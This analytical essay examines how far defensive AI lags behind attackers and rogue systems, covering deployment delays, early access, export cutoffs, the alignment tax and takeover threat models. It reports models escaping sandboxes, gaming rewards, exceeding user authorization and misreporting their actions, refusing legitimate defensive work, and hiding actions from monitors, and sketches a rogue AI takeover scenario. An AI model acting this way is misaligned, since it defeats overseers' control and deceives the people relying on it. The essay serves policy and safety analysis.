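| Task | Cost of using a weaker model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Applying standard protections to every machine | Small | alias2-mini equaled Opus 4.6 on both small networks |
| Choosing among prepared responses | Probably small | The cheap drone model matched the stronger one |
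| Noticing a noisy attacker | Unclear | alias2-mini was faster on one network and saw nothing on the other |
| Recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code | Varies by flaw | Small models found the obvious flaw, mostly missed the subtle one, and raised many false alarms |
| Searching a large program for unknown flaws | Probably large | Weaker models rarely succeeded without hints |
| Working out how to stop an attack in progress | Large | alias2-mini did no better than having no defender on the company network |

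Defenders can sometimes replace a task that needs a strong model with one that doesn't. The attacker compromised the company network largely through default and reused passwords, and enforcing a rule against them beforehand would have required no AI. The attacker would then have needed another way in, and alias2-mini would have had less to work out during the attack. Such preparation works best against methods people already know. An AI system well ahead of the defenders' is the most likely to find a method they don't know, and they would then have to devise a response during the attack.

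## Delays between having a defensive AI and being protected

Defenders who prepare before an attack need less from their AI during it, but preparing takes time even with a model that could do all the work. They therefore face two lags. The *model lag* is how far their AI is behind the leading system. The *deployment lag* is the time between an AI system becoming able to do a piece of defensive work and that work starting to protect people.

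Suppose a bank's AI is as good as the leading system, but the bank takes five months to install the fixes its AI recommends. Its computers are then free only of the flaws that the AI could find five months ago. If the steps follow one another,

lag of the protection = model lag + deployment lag

A second bank's AI is four months behind, but the bank installs fixes in two weeks. Its total lag is four and a half months, so it is slightly better protected than the first.

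In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the products built on them and people's use of those products advance at different speeds. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factories had to change their layout and management first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the risks of AI as well as its benefits. That is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI system, because it doesn't have to retrain staff before it uses a new ability.

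### From a capable model to an installed fix

At least six steps separate a capable model from a protected computer. The figures below come mostly from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its early-access program for defenders, and Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations with weak security.

| Step | Best available measurement |
|---|---|
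| Getting access to the model | A comparable model was on general sale within about five weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's announcement |
| Buying it | None |
| Fitting it into existing systems | None for AI; Equifax spent two years on a security overhaul without finishing it |
| Finding flaws | Hundreds of serious flaws at most partner organizations within a month |
| Checking flaws and writing fixes | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw |
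| Installing fixes | 32% of British businesses had a policy of doing so within two weeks |

AI can now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By May 22, 2026, people had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

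The average of two weeks per fix may be too low. If it covers only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, it leaves out the slowest cases, and 455 of the 530 flaws were still open. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon and thought it was missing some that maintainers had made without announcing them. It also acknowledges that its reports are adding to the load on an overloaded system.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This total includes minor flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. At this step, a weaker model may protect more people than a stronger one if only the weaker model's users have staff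 to act on its findings.

AI companies can shorten some of the other steps. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building its models into security products that organizations already use, so those organizations can skip part of the buying and fitting. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes made and installed. Fitting will probably remain slow for some tools. Murphy and Stone point out that code-review tools work almost anywhere because there are few programming languages, while a tool that watches a company's network has to fit that company's unique setup.

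### Why late installers stay exposed

Murphy and Stone divide organizations into a "leading edge", such as Google, which can act on new defensive research within months, and a "trailing edge", which runs old software and has too few security staff. Most of the debate about whether AI favors attackers or defenders assumes that defenders will invest in response to a threat. Murphy and Stone think a large share of companies won't invest, or can't do so in time.

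Two cyberattacks in 2017 exploited flaws that already had fixes. Microsoft released a fix about two months before WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. In March of that year, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in its web software and fixed most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed for about eleven weeks, taking records on some 148 million Americans. Equifax had been told in an earlier audit to keep an accurate list of its systems and automate its updates, but it had done neither.

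Organizations like these have escaped most attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and look for targets worth their time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each attack cheaper. A rogue system might also attack a small firm for things a criminal wouldn't want, such as computers to run copies of itself.

A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows which code was faulty, and AI can turn that into a working attack. Stone and his colleagues built a set of test attacks on known flaws, and one of the paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only the published descriptions, the history of changes to the code and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. A firm that installs fixes after two weeks is therefore exposed for most of that time, and the attacker's AI can be weaker than the AI that found the flaw. Simply adding the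 model lag to the deployment lag understates the danger of late installation, because a long deployment lag helps nearly any attacker, while a long model lag helps only those with better AI than the defender's.

Murphy and Stone consider installation a worse bottleneck than writing fixes. They cite Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' software. It reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of its findings before its deadline for making them public. Anthropic's figures from 2026 suggest that this no longer holds for volunteer projects receiving large numbers of reports. Even if fixes were written faster, exposed firms would remain exposed until they installed them.

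An AI system that reads network traffic and keeps a current list of a company's software would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, even if it weren't the best model available. Someone at the company would still have to buy it, connect it and act on its findings.

### Giving defenders a head start

An AI company can offset some of these delays by letting defenders use a dangerous model before anyone else. For example, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic 2026). By late May, Anthropic had about 50 partners. Many of them make software that billions of people use, so one repair can protect many people.

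Defenders' head start lasted only about five weeks if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. Anthropic follows the industry custom of giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so most of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed when GPT-5.5 went on sale. To exploit them with GPT-5.5, attackers would have had to get past its safeguards and find the same flaws.

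OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved users of its Daybreak program. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer filters, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal commitments. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key.

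The two levels differ greatly in what the models agree to do. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks, the models completed these shares:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue can still be useful despite its low score, because most defenders rarely need to build attacks. But teams without Red access have to confirm some reported flaws by hand, and a model that could do the work may refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

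OpenAI's next model, Astra, widened the gap between the AI that exists and the AI most defenders can use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported only that OpenAI couldn't rule out such abilities. In September, OpenAI classified the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, as critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

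### Who is delayed when a company withholds a model

Withholding an AI model to slow attackers also slows every defender without access to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this trade-off to compare four policies for an AI model that could be used for attack or defense: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release of the weights with almost no safeguards.

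The crucial quantity is how fast each group can get an adequate substitute. A spy agency might steal the weights, copy the model's behavior through its public interface or use a rival's release, while a small hospital may have none of these options. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds a substitute, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has none after t years is

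e^(−λt)

and this is also the share of the group that an immediate release would have helped by then. With Commey's illustrative rates, 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting after a year. Withholding then hurts defenders more. With rates of 0.2 and 1.5, 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders would be waiting, and withholding does what its supporters hope.

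The best argument for withholding a model is that releasing it would give unskilled attackers nearly all of its power at once, and most of them have no other way to get such a model. Safeguards on a released model can still deter unskilled attackers, even though experts can remove them.

Early access helps only if the chosen defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

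μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies the formula to four cases. The first uses the rates from Commey's example of a nearly empty window, and the second uses those from the paper's baseline. The other two are rough guesses at conditions in 2026.

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Five-week window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
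| 24 months | 3 months | 4% | 11% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 20% | 70% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 28% | 57% |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 84% | 90% |

In the third case, lengthening the window from five weeks to a year about doubles the chance of success. Cutting deployment time from three months to two weeks triples it without lengthening the window. In the first case, the chance of success would be only 11% even with an unlimited window. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to results, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than to a date.

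Early access does harm when it keeps everyone else waiting and the defenders who get it achieve little, because they deploy slowly, cover only a small part of what needs protecting, or face attackers who already have a substitute. Commey compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Early access was best in 31% of them, and immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%. Early access did well where misuse by unskilled attackers was a serious problem, and permanent control did well where misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow. The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and nobody has measured the main inputs, including the time from getting a model to having working protection.

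A rogue leading system is the extreme case of an attacker that already has a substitute for the withheld model, because it has the capability itself. Withholding the model from defenders therefore can't delay the system. A head start helps against such a system only if defenders get it before the system turns on them. After that, the only reason to withhold the model is to delay human criminals.

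### When a foreign government cuts off access

Defenders can also lose a model they already use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and foreign users got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days.

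A British hospital that relied on Fable would have had to switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. An open-weight model would have put it several months behind on cyber tasks, on top of the time it needed to switch. Governments might well issue such orders during an AI emergency, when foreign defenders would need the models most.

Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can avoid this by training their own leading models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power needed to train them. A more realistic aim is for countries to run open-weight models on computers within their borders, which the two estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such models can handle much routine defense, including sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first, though Woodward and Rogoyski regard this trailing AI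 as a minimum that falls short of parity.

One such fallback, the Chinese model Kimi K3, did worse than the best closed models when testers gave it 41 known flaws in a browser component and asked for working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, complete control over what the program runs, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Political pressure could remove this fallback too, since the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July. Attackers can ignore such limits, so restrictions fall mainly on the defenders who obey them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own lawful copies and the machines to run them.

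### Defending within the law

The same imbalance affects what defensive AI may do once it is running. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that an AI system that reliably follows its owners' intentions has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A rogue system can spread to hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into working for it. Barten and Martin distinguish five legal forms that defensive AI could take.

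| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Stop a system that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime, and works only on its own territory |
| Army | Act abroad | The laws of war, the risk of escalation, and usually no action against its own citizens |
| Security service | Act in secret at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict |
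| Head of state or its close adviser | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate |

No form covers every case. If a rogue system gained power through legal persuasion alone, police would have no grounds to stop it. The owner's consent also matters. OpenAI was willing to stop its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but an owner who wants an AI system to take power, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, would refuse. Looser rules for defensive AI would help with this, though otto.barten and Martin warn that they could also threaten citizens.

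The law also prolongs the deployment lag. A security company whose AI finds an unprotected server at another firm can warn the firm, but it generally can't log in and install the fix. Courts can make exceptions. In April 2021, US officials announced that a court had let the FBI delete hackers' software from hundreds of mail servers without asking the owners first. The announcement came about six weeks after Microsoft released fixes for the flaws the hackers had used. The operation didn't install those fixes, and it covered only servers in the United States.

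Operating legally also has advantages. otto.barten and Martin list money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities, but they don't estimate how far these offset the restrictions. The advantages are considerable in cyber defense, where Glasswing's partners gave Mythos Preview access to their own code, and companies such as Microsoft and Apple can send a fix to millions of customers who trust it. A rogue system has to steal the code and trick people into installing anything. Its freedom to break the law is most useful in the first hours of an attack, before defenders can get permission to act outside their own systems. The defenders' advantages grow as more institutions join in.

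### Whether people build defenses before the harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubt that people build defenses in time applies to all these steps, though the history of AI in cyber defense includes some counterexamples. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. The next month, Anthropic detected the first publicly reported spying campaign that AI carried out largely by itself. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws, found one in the widely used database program SQLite. Until then only attackers had known of the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to Google. Anthropic also started Glasswing before models like Mythos were on general sale.

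These examples come from a field that faces attacks every day and has customers who pay for protection. The DARPA contest came before large autonomous attacks by AI, but long after hacking had become a costly problem. So the examples are weaker evidence that people would prepare for a kind of harm that has never occurred, such as an engineered pandemic.

They also concern building tools, and Yudkowsky's doubt is better founded about using them. Murphy and Stone report that companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after they are attacked themselves. Experian, a direct competitor of Equifax, had a breach of similar size a few years before Equifax did, yet Equifax still did not carry out the recommendations of its own audit.

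## The alignment tax: what it costs to make the defenders' AI trustworthy

A bank that installs every fix on time still needs a model it can trust. Before releasing a new model, a developer trains it to follow instructions, tests it, and adds software to monitor it. This work takes time and computing power, and it can make the model worse at some tasks. The alignment tax is the total delay, extra computing power and lost performance, compared with an unrestricted system of the same kind. Defenders can't avoid this tax because they need AI that won't act against them, so it adds to their model lag.

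According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appears in an August 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in EA Forum's *alignment tax* includes Yudkowsky's 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, if the tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, and people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

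### Forms of the tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates the time a developer spends, the effort and money it spends, and the performance the model loses. Restricted access is a fourth tax that matters for defenders, because a developer may build a capability and then deliberately keep most customers from using it.

| Form | Example | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Months of safety training and testing | Their model is older |
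| Extra training and running cost | Monitors that use computing power | They can run fewer copies for the same money |
| Lost capability | Lower test scores after safety training | Each copy is weaker |
| Withheld capability | A model that refuses to write attack code | The model could do the work but won't do it for them |

Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings of its answers. He guesses that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built from. The first round of collecting examples, training and testing took about nine months. Later rounds took about three, because OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code.

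Leike also suggests measuring lost capability by how much more computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one answer on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a reader of his post corrected him.) This method works only when extra attempts help, which they wouldn't if safety training had removed a skill completely.

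### Why a rogue system escapes most of it

A rogue system that has escaped its developer's computers doesn't wait for approval, run monitors on itself or refuse to write attack code. If safety training made it weaker or more hesitant, it can try to undo that training. Before it escapes, it is subject to part of the alignment tax, because the developer's monitors restrict what it can do.

A rogue system that wants to build a more capable successor may also have to make sure the successor shares its goals, which is the same technical problem its developers failed to solve. So a rogue system has less of an advantage over careful developers if it needs a much better successor to win than if it is already capable enough to act.

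### How a lead pays for the tax

Suppose a careful developer is L months ahead of a reckless rival and spends T months on alignment, while the rival spends none. The careful developer's trusted model is then ahead of the rival's by

L − T

months, and a negative result means that it is behind. With a five-month lead and a three-month tax, the careful developer still leads by two months. With a two-month lead, it trails by one.

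| Careful developer's lead | Time spent on alignment | Against the reckless rival | Against a rogue system from its own laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3 months | 2 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | 3 months | 1 month behind | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month ahead | 1 month behind |

The last column is the worst case for defenders. If the rogue system comes from the careful developer's own laboratory, the leading system exists before the safety work is finished, so the developer's lead over its rivals doesn't help and the trusted version trails by the whole alignment tax. If the rogue system can't improve after it escapes, the trusted version should catch up in three months. But the escape would show that the developer's safety methods had failed, and finding better ones could take much longer than that.

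If the rival also spends time on alignment, only the difference between the two delays affects the lead. A law that made every developer spend three months on alignment would leave a two-month lead intact. Such a rule protects careful developers from rivals, but it doesn't shorten the lag behind a rogue system from their own laboratories.

The result also depends on whether the safety work delays the next model. A developer may be able to start training a new model while it is still testing the last one. If it can't, it loses three months with every generation. The table starts from a five-month lead.

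| Generation | Lead if alignment delays only the release | Lead if it also delays the next training run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 2 months | −1 month |
| Third | 2 months | −4 months |

A delay in training is therefore more damaging than a delay in release, and several of the pauses in 2026 were delays in training.

Competition makes it hard to use a lead this way. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies selling language models, because customers can easily switch. He gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped the promise in February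 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some of its training that summer, but only after its models had broken into real systems.

### Costs in computing power and accuracy

The extra computing power is the easiest part of the alignment tax to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. Simple detectors check the models' internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more computing power. The percentage varies substantially with the kind of work.

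The classifiers that screen customers' conversations now need much less computing. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that theirs added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. A year later they reported a version that added about 1%, partly because a check that used little computing screened everything and sent only suspicious conversations on to one that used more.

Such overheads cost a user cents per task. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task in November 2026 on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A 20% overhead would add 80 cents. For the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost $1.01 per task, it would add about 20 cents.

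The same figures give a rough estimate of the delay that overhead causes. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was released 75 days earlier and cost $6.24 per task. Judging by these two models, the price of a given score halves about every four weeks, so a 20% overhead sets a user back by about a week. One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, though, and if prices halved only every six months, the setback would be about seven weeks.

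Lost accuracy can be more serious. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training it on blunt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 30 points. A gentler method lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but the model still answered many of the harmful requests. These losses are probably near the high end, because the safety training came after the reasoning training had finished. Some scores also fell when OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, but Leike reports that mixing the original training data back in mostly fixed the problem.

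### Costs in time

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen the systems in which it trains and tests models. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

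A second pause began on September 20, after a model in training found a way around the barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI resumed on October 1, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). The two pauses total about 25 days, or a third of the time between July 20, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and October 1. The time lost could be less, because some work continued, or more, because the biggest run was delayed longer.

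Anthropic's delays started earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how some of the company's training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, rewarded cheating. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. By spring, its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, so in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Also in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. After the summer's incidents, it also paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

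The company also tested what happens when a developer skips this checking, by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be vulnerable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This suggests that spending time on checking improves a model's behavior, at least by reducing cheating.

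### A shelved model

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests, the model went beyond what users had authorized and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to choose between persistence and keeping the model from taking unsafe or unauthorized actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

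The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than they would have for an October release.

In the meantime, they could buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results on two safety tests, which apparently used the older GPT-6 Astra.

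| Model | Failures in a computer-use safety test | Attempts to get around a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

Because of OpenAI's caution, an army or a bank could buy two other models but not the one OpenAI shelved. They probably lost little, since GPT-6 Astra was still for sale and better behaved. But OpenAI still had the shelved model, and if that model had gone rogue, defenders outside the company would have had to face it with its predecessor.

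### Withheld abilities

One form of the alignment tax is withheld capability, as in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Claude Fable 5, which ordinary customers can use, has classifiers that block prohibited cyber work, such as writing malware. Claude Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards and is available to selected partners. Anthropic published one system card, or safety report, for both, and they appear to be the same underlying model.

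The safeguards do little harm to general performance. Mynavi News reports that a later model in the same line, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index in November, with 65 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 62. The loss is concentrated in particular tasks. When OpenAI compared the two models on a test of professional work, it excluded nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model. Safeguards probably caused the switches, though this is not confirmed. If so, users got a weaker model on those tasks.

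Safety checks can make an AI refuse tasks that matter to cyber defenders. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, "including defensive cybersecurity", and Hugging Face had already run into such refusals in July.

A company can reverse withholding quickly, unlike the other forms of the tax. Retraining a model to be trustworthy takes weeks or months, while giving a power company's security team access to Mythos 5 takes a decision and some identity checks. So the lag from withholding depends partly on policy, though defenders would still need time to put the model to use.

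### Months and cents

The table puts these costs side by side.

| Precaution | Size | Likely effect on the defenders' lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% more computing | About a week, if prices keep falling as they did in autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic's classifiers | 23.7% more computing in 2025, about 1% in 2026 | Negligible by 2026 |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Two weeks or more |
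| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic's freeze on environment changes | About a month | Unclear, since training could go on with the existing environments |
| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training | Several weeks | Up to several weeks |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No new Astra until November 17 | Two and a half to seven weeks |
| Limits on Mythos 5 and on Astra's cyber abilities | Access for selected users only | As long as the limits last |

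Monitoring and screening cost cents, but pauses and canceled releases can delay a company by weeks. All the documented delays are shorter than three months, though Kokotajlo expects the alignment tax to set companies back by more than that.

The real tax may well be higher than the table suggests. The companies were making models safe enough to sell, which is a lower standard than trusting them to help stop a takeover. The work also did not fully succeed. In an assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production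 safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Some of the cost won't recur. OpenAI has built an offline copy of part of the web for training its models and can reuse it for the next one. Some of the companies' 2026 costs were for protections they could have built earlier, perhaps for less, without stopping anything.

### Whether safety and usefulness go together

Some alignment work makes a model more useful, so the tax can be negative. Raters on average preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on many tests but raised or preserved those of larger ones. If every kind of alignment made models more useful, it wouldn't set defenders back,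 and even reckless developers would make their AI trustworthy.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, gives the view some recent support. In a simulation of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that in AISI's own simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks. The tests measured different situations, and together they suggest that OpenAI removed one kind of misbehavior but not the general tendency to misbehave.

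The view is most convincing for faults that customers notice. A firm whose AI deletes the wrong files will complain or switch to a competitor, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the fault. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a system that does excellent work while hiding its aims, because they can't tell it from a trustworthy one. Defenders most need to be able to trust that their AI isn't hiding its aims. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that usefulness and trustworthiness can conflict even in ordinary work, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may be more likely to get around a rule.

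### Letting AI do the safety work

AI could also reduce the tax by doing more of the alignment research. Anthropic has experimented with what it calls automated alignment researchers, copies of Claude that run safety experiments on their own. Leike argues that a performance tax matters much less in alignment research than in a product, because the research doesn't have to beat a competitor. Suppose the computing for alignment work on a new model would normally cost 1% of the model's development cost, and using only trustworthy AI for that work adds a tax of 1,000%. The work would still cost only 11% of the development cost. At a tax of 10,000%, it would cost slightly more than developing the model.

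This calculation concerns money, but Leike stresses that time still matters. He says that if alignment falls behind capability, people would have to slow or stop AI progress, which would be hard to coordinate. He also warns that the tax could compound if it rose sharply with each generation of AI. AI shortens the delay most where its results are easy to check. During the September pause, OpenAI used agents to look for ways out of its training systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, which engineers could confirm and fix. An AI researcher's claim that a new model has no hidden aims is much harder to check, and a person may need weeks to decide whether to believe it.

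### Why the tax may rise with capability

Leike argues that most of the cost of a given alignment method doesn't depend on the model's size. Training a model to follow instructions would take about as much effort if the model were ten times larger, so the tax should fall as a share of the total cost as models become more expensive. This holds only while the method works. Once people can no longer judge a model's answers well enough to train it, developers have to build new methods, and the experience that cut OpenAI's time from nine months to three helps less.

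The tax may therefore rise in jumps. It would fall for a while as a developer got better at a method, then rise sharply when the method no longer worked well enough on a new model. Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to prevent as models advance. Its trouble in the spring of 2026 fits this pattern, since checks that had kept up with earlier models fell behind. Requirements also tighten as models become more capable. OpenAI first required its new monitoring for training and tests with tools on models at Sol's level or above. Once it judged that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

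Even if the alignment tax stays the same in months, it leaves the trusted model further behind as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves the trusted model behind by a factor of about 1.1. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same pause leaves it behind by a factor of 2, and a second two-week pause makes that 4. A developer whose AI is speeding up its own research would have the strongest reason to skip the pause when it knew least about the systems it was building.

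## Whether one undefended route is enough for a takeover

Defenders who accept these delays get AI they can trust, but they still have to choose what to protect with it. A government might secure its power stations and payment systems but have no defense ready against an engineered virus. Pessimists think one such gap could be enough for a rogue AI to take over, so defenders would have to block every route.

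If one undefended route can be enough for a takeover, the tolerable lag for a whole society is the shortest tolerable lag on any route that would be enough by itself. Suppose defenders could run two years behind on hacking and one year behind on persuasion, but only two weeks behind on biological weapons. Their overall tolerable lag would be two weeks, and better network security wouldn't lengthen it.

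### The single domain theorem

otto.barten and Martin give the argument its most compact form, which they call the "single domain theorem". If attackers can beat defenders in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This is true almost by definition. The real dispute is whether any single domain is sufficient, and the two concede that they don't know how strong an AI system would have to be in one domain to win through it.

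In one example, an AI system escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This plan needs hacking, persuasion and access to a weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of those steps. The example is better evidence that a takeover might take few steps than that one undefended domain is enough.

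The table lists their ratings, which they call speculative, for each domain. The last column is a rough guess at what a winner in that domain would still need for a takeover.

| Domain | Who has the advantage, in their view | What a rogue system that won there would probably still need |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | A laboratory and a way to release the pathogen |
| Hacking | Attackers, moderately | Control of weapons or supplies that people can't take back by hand |
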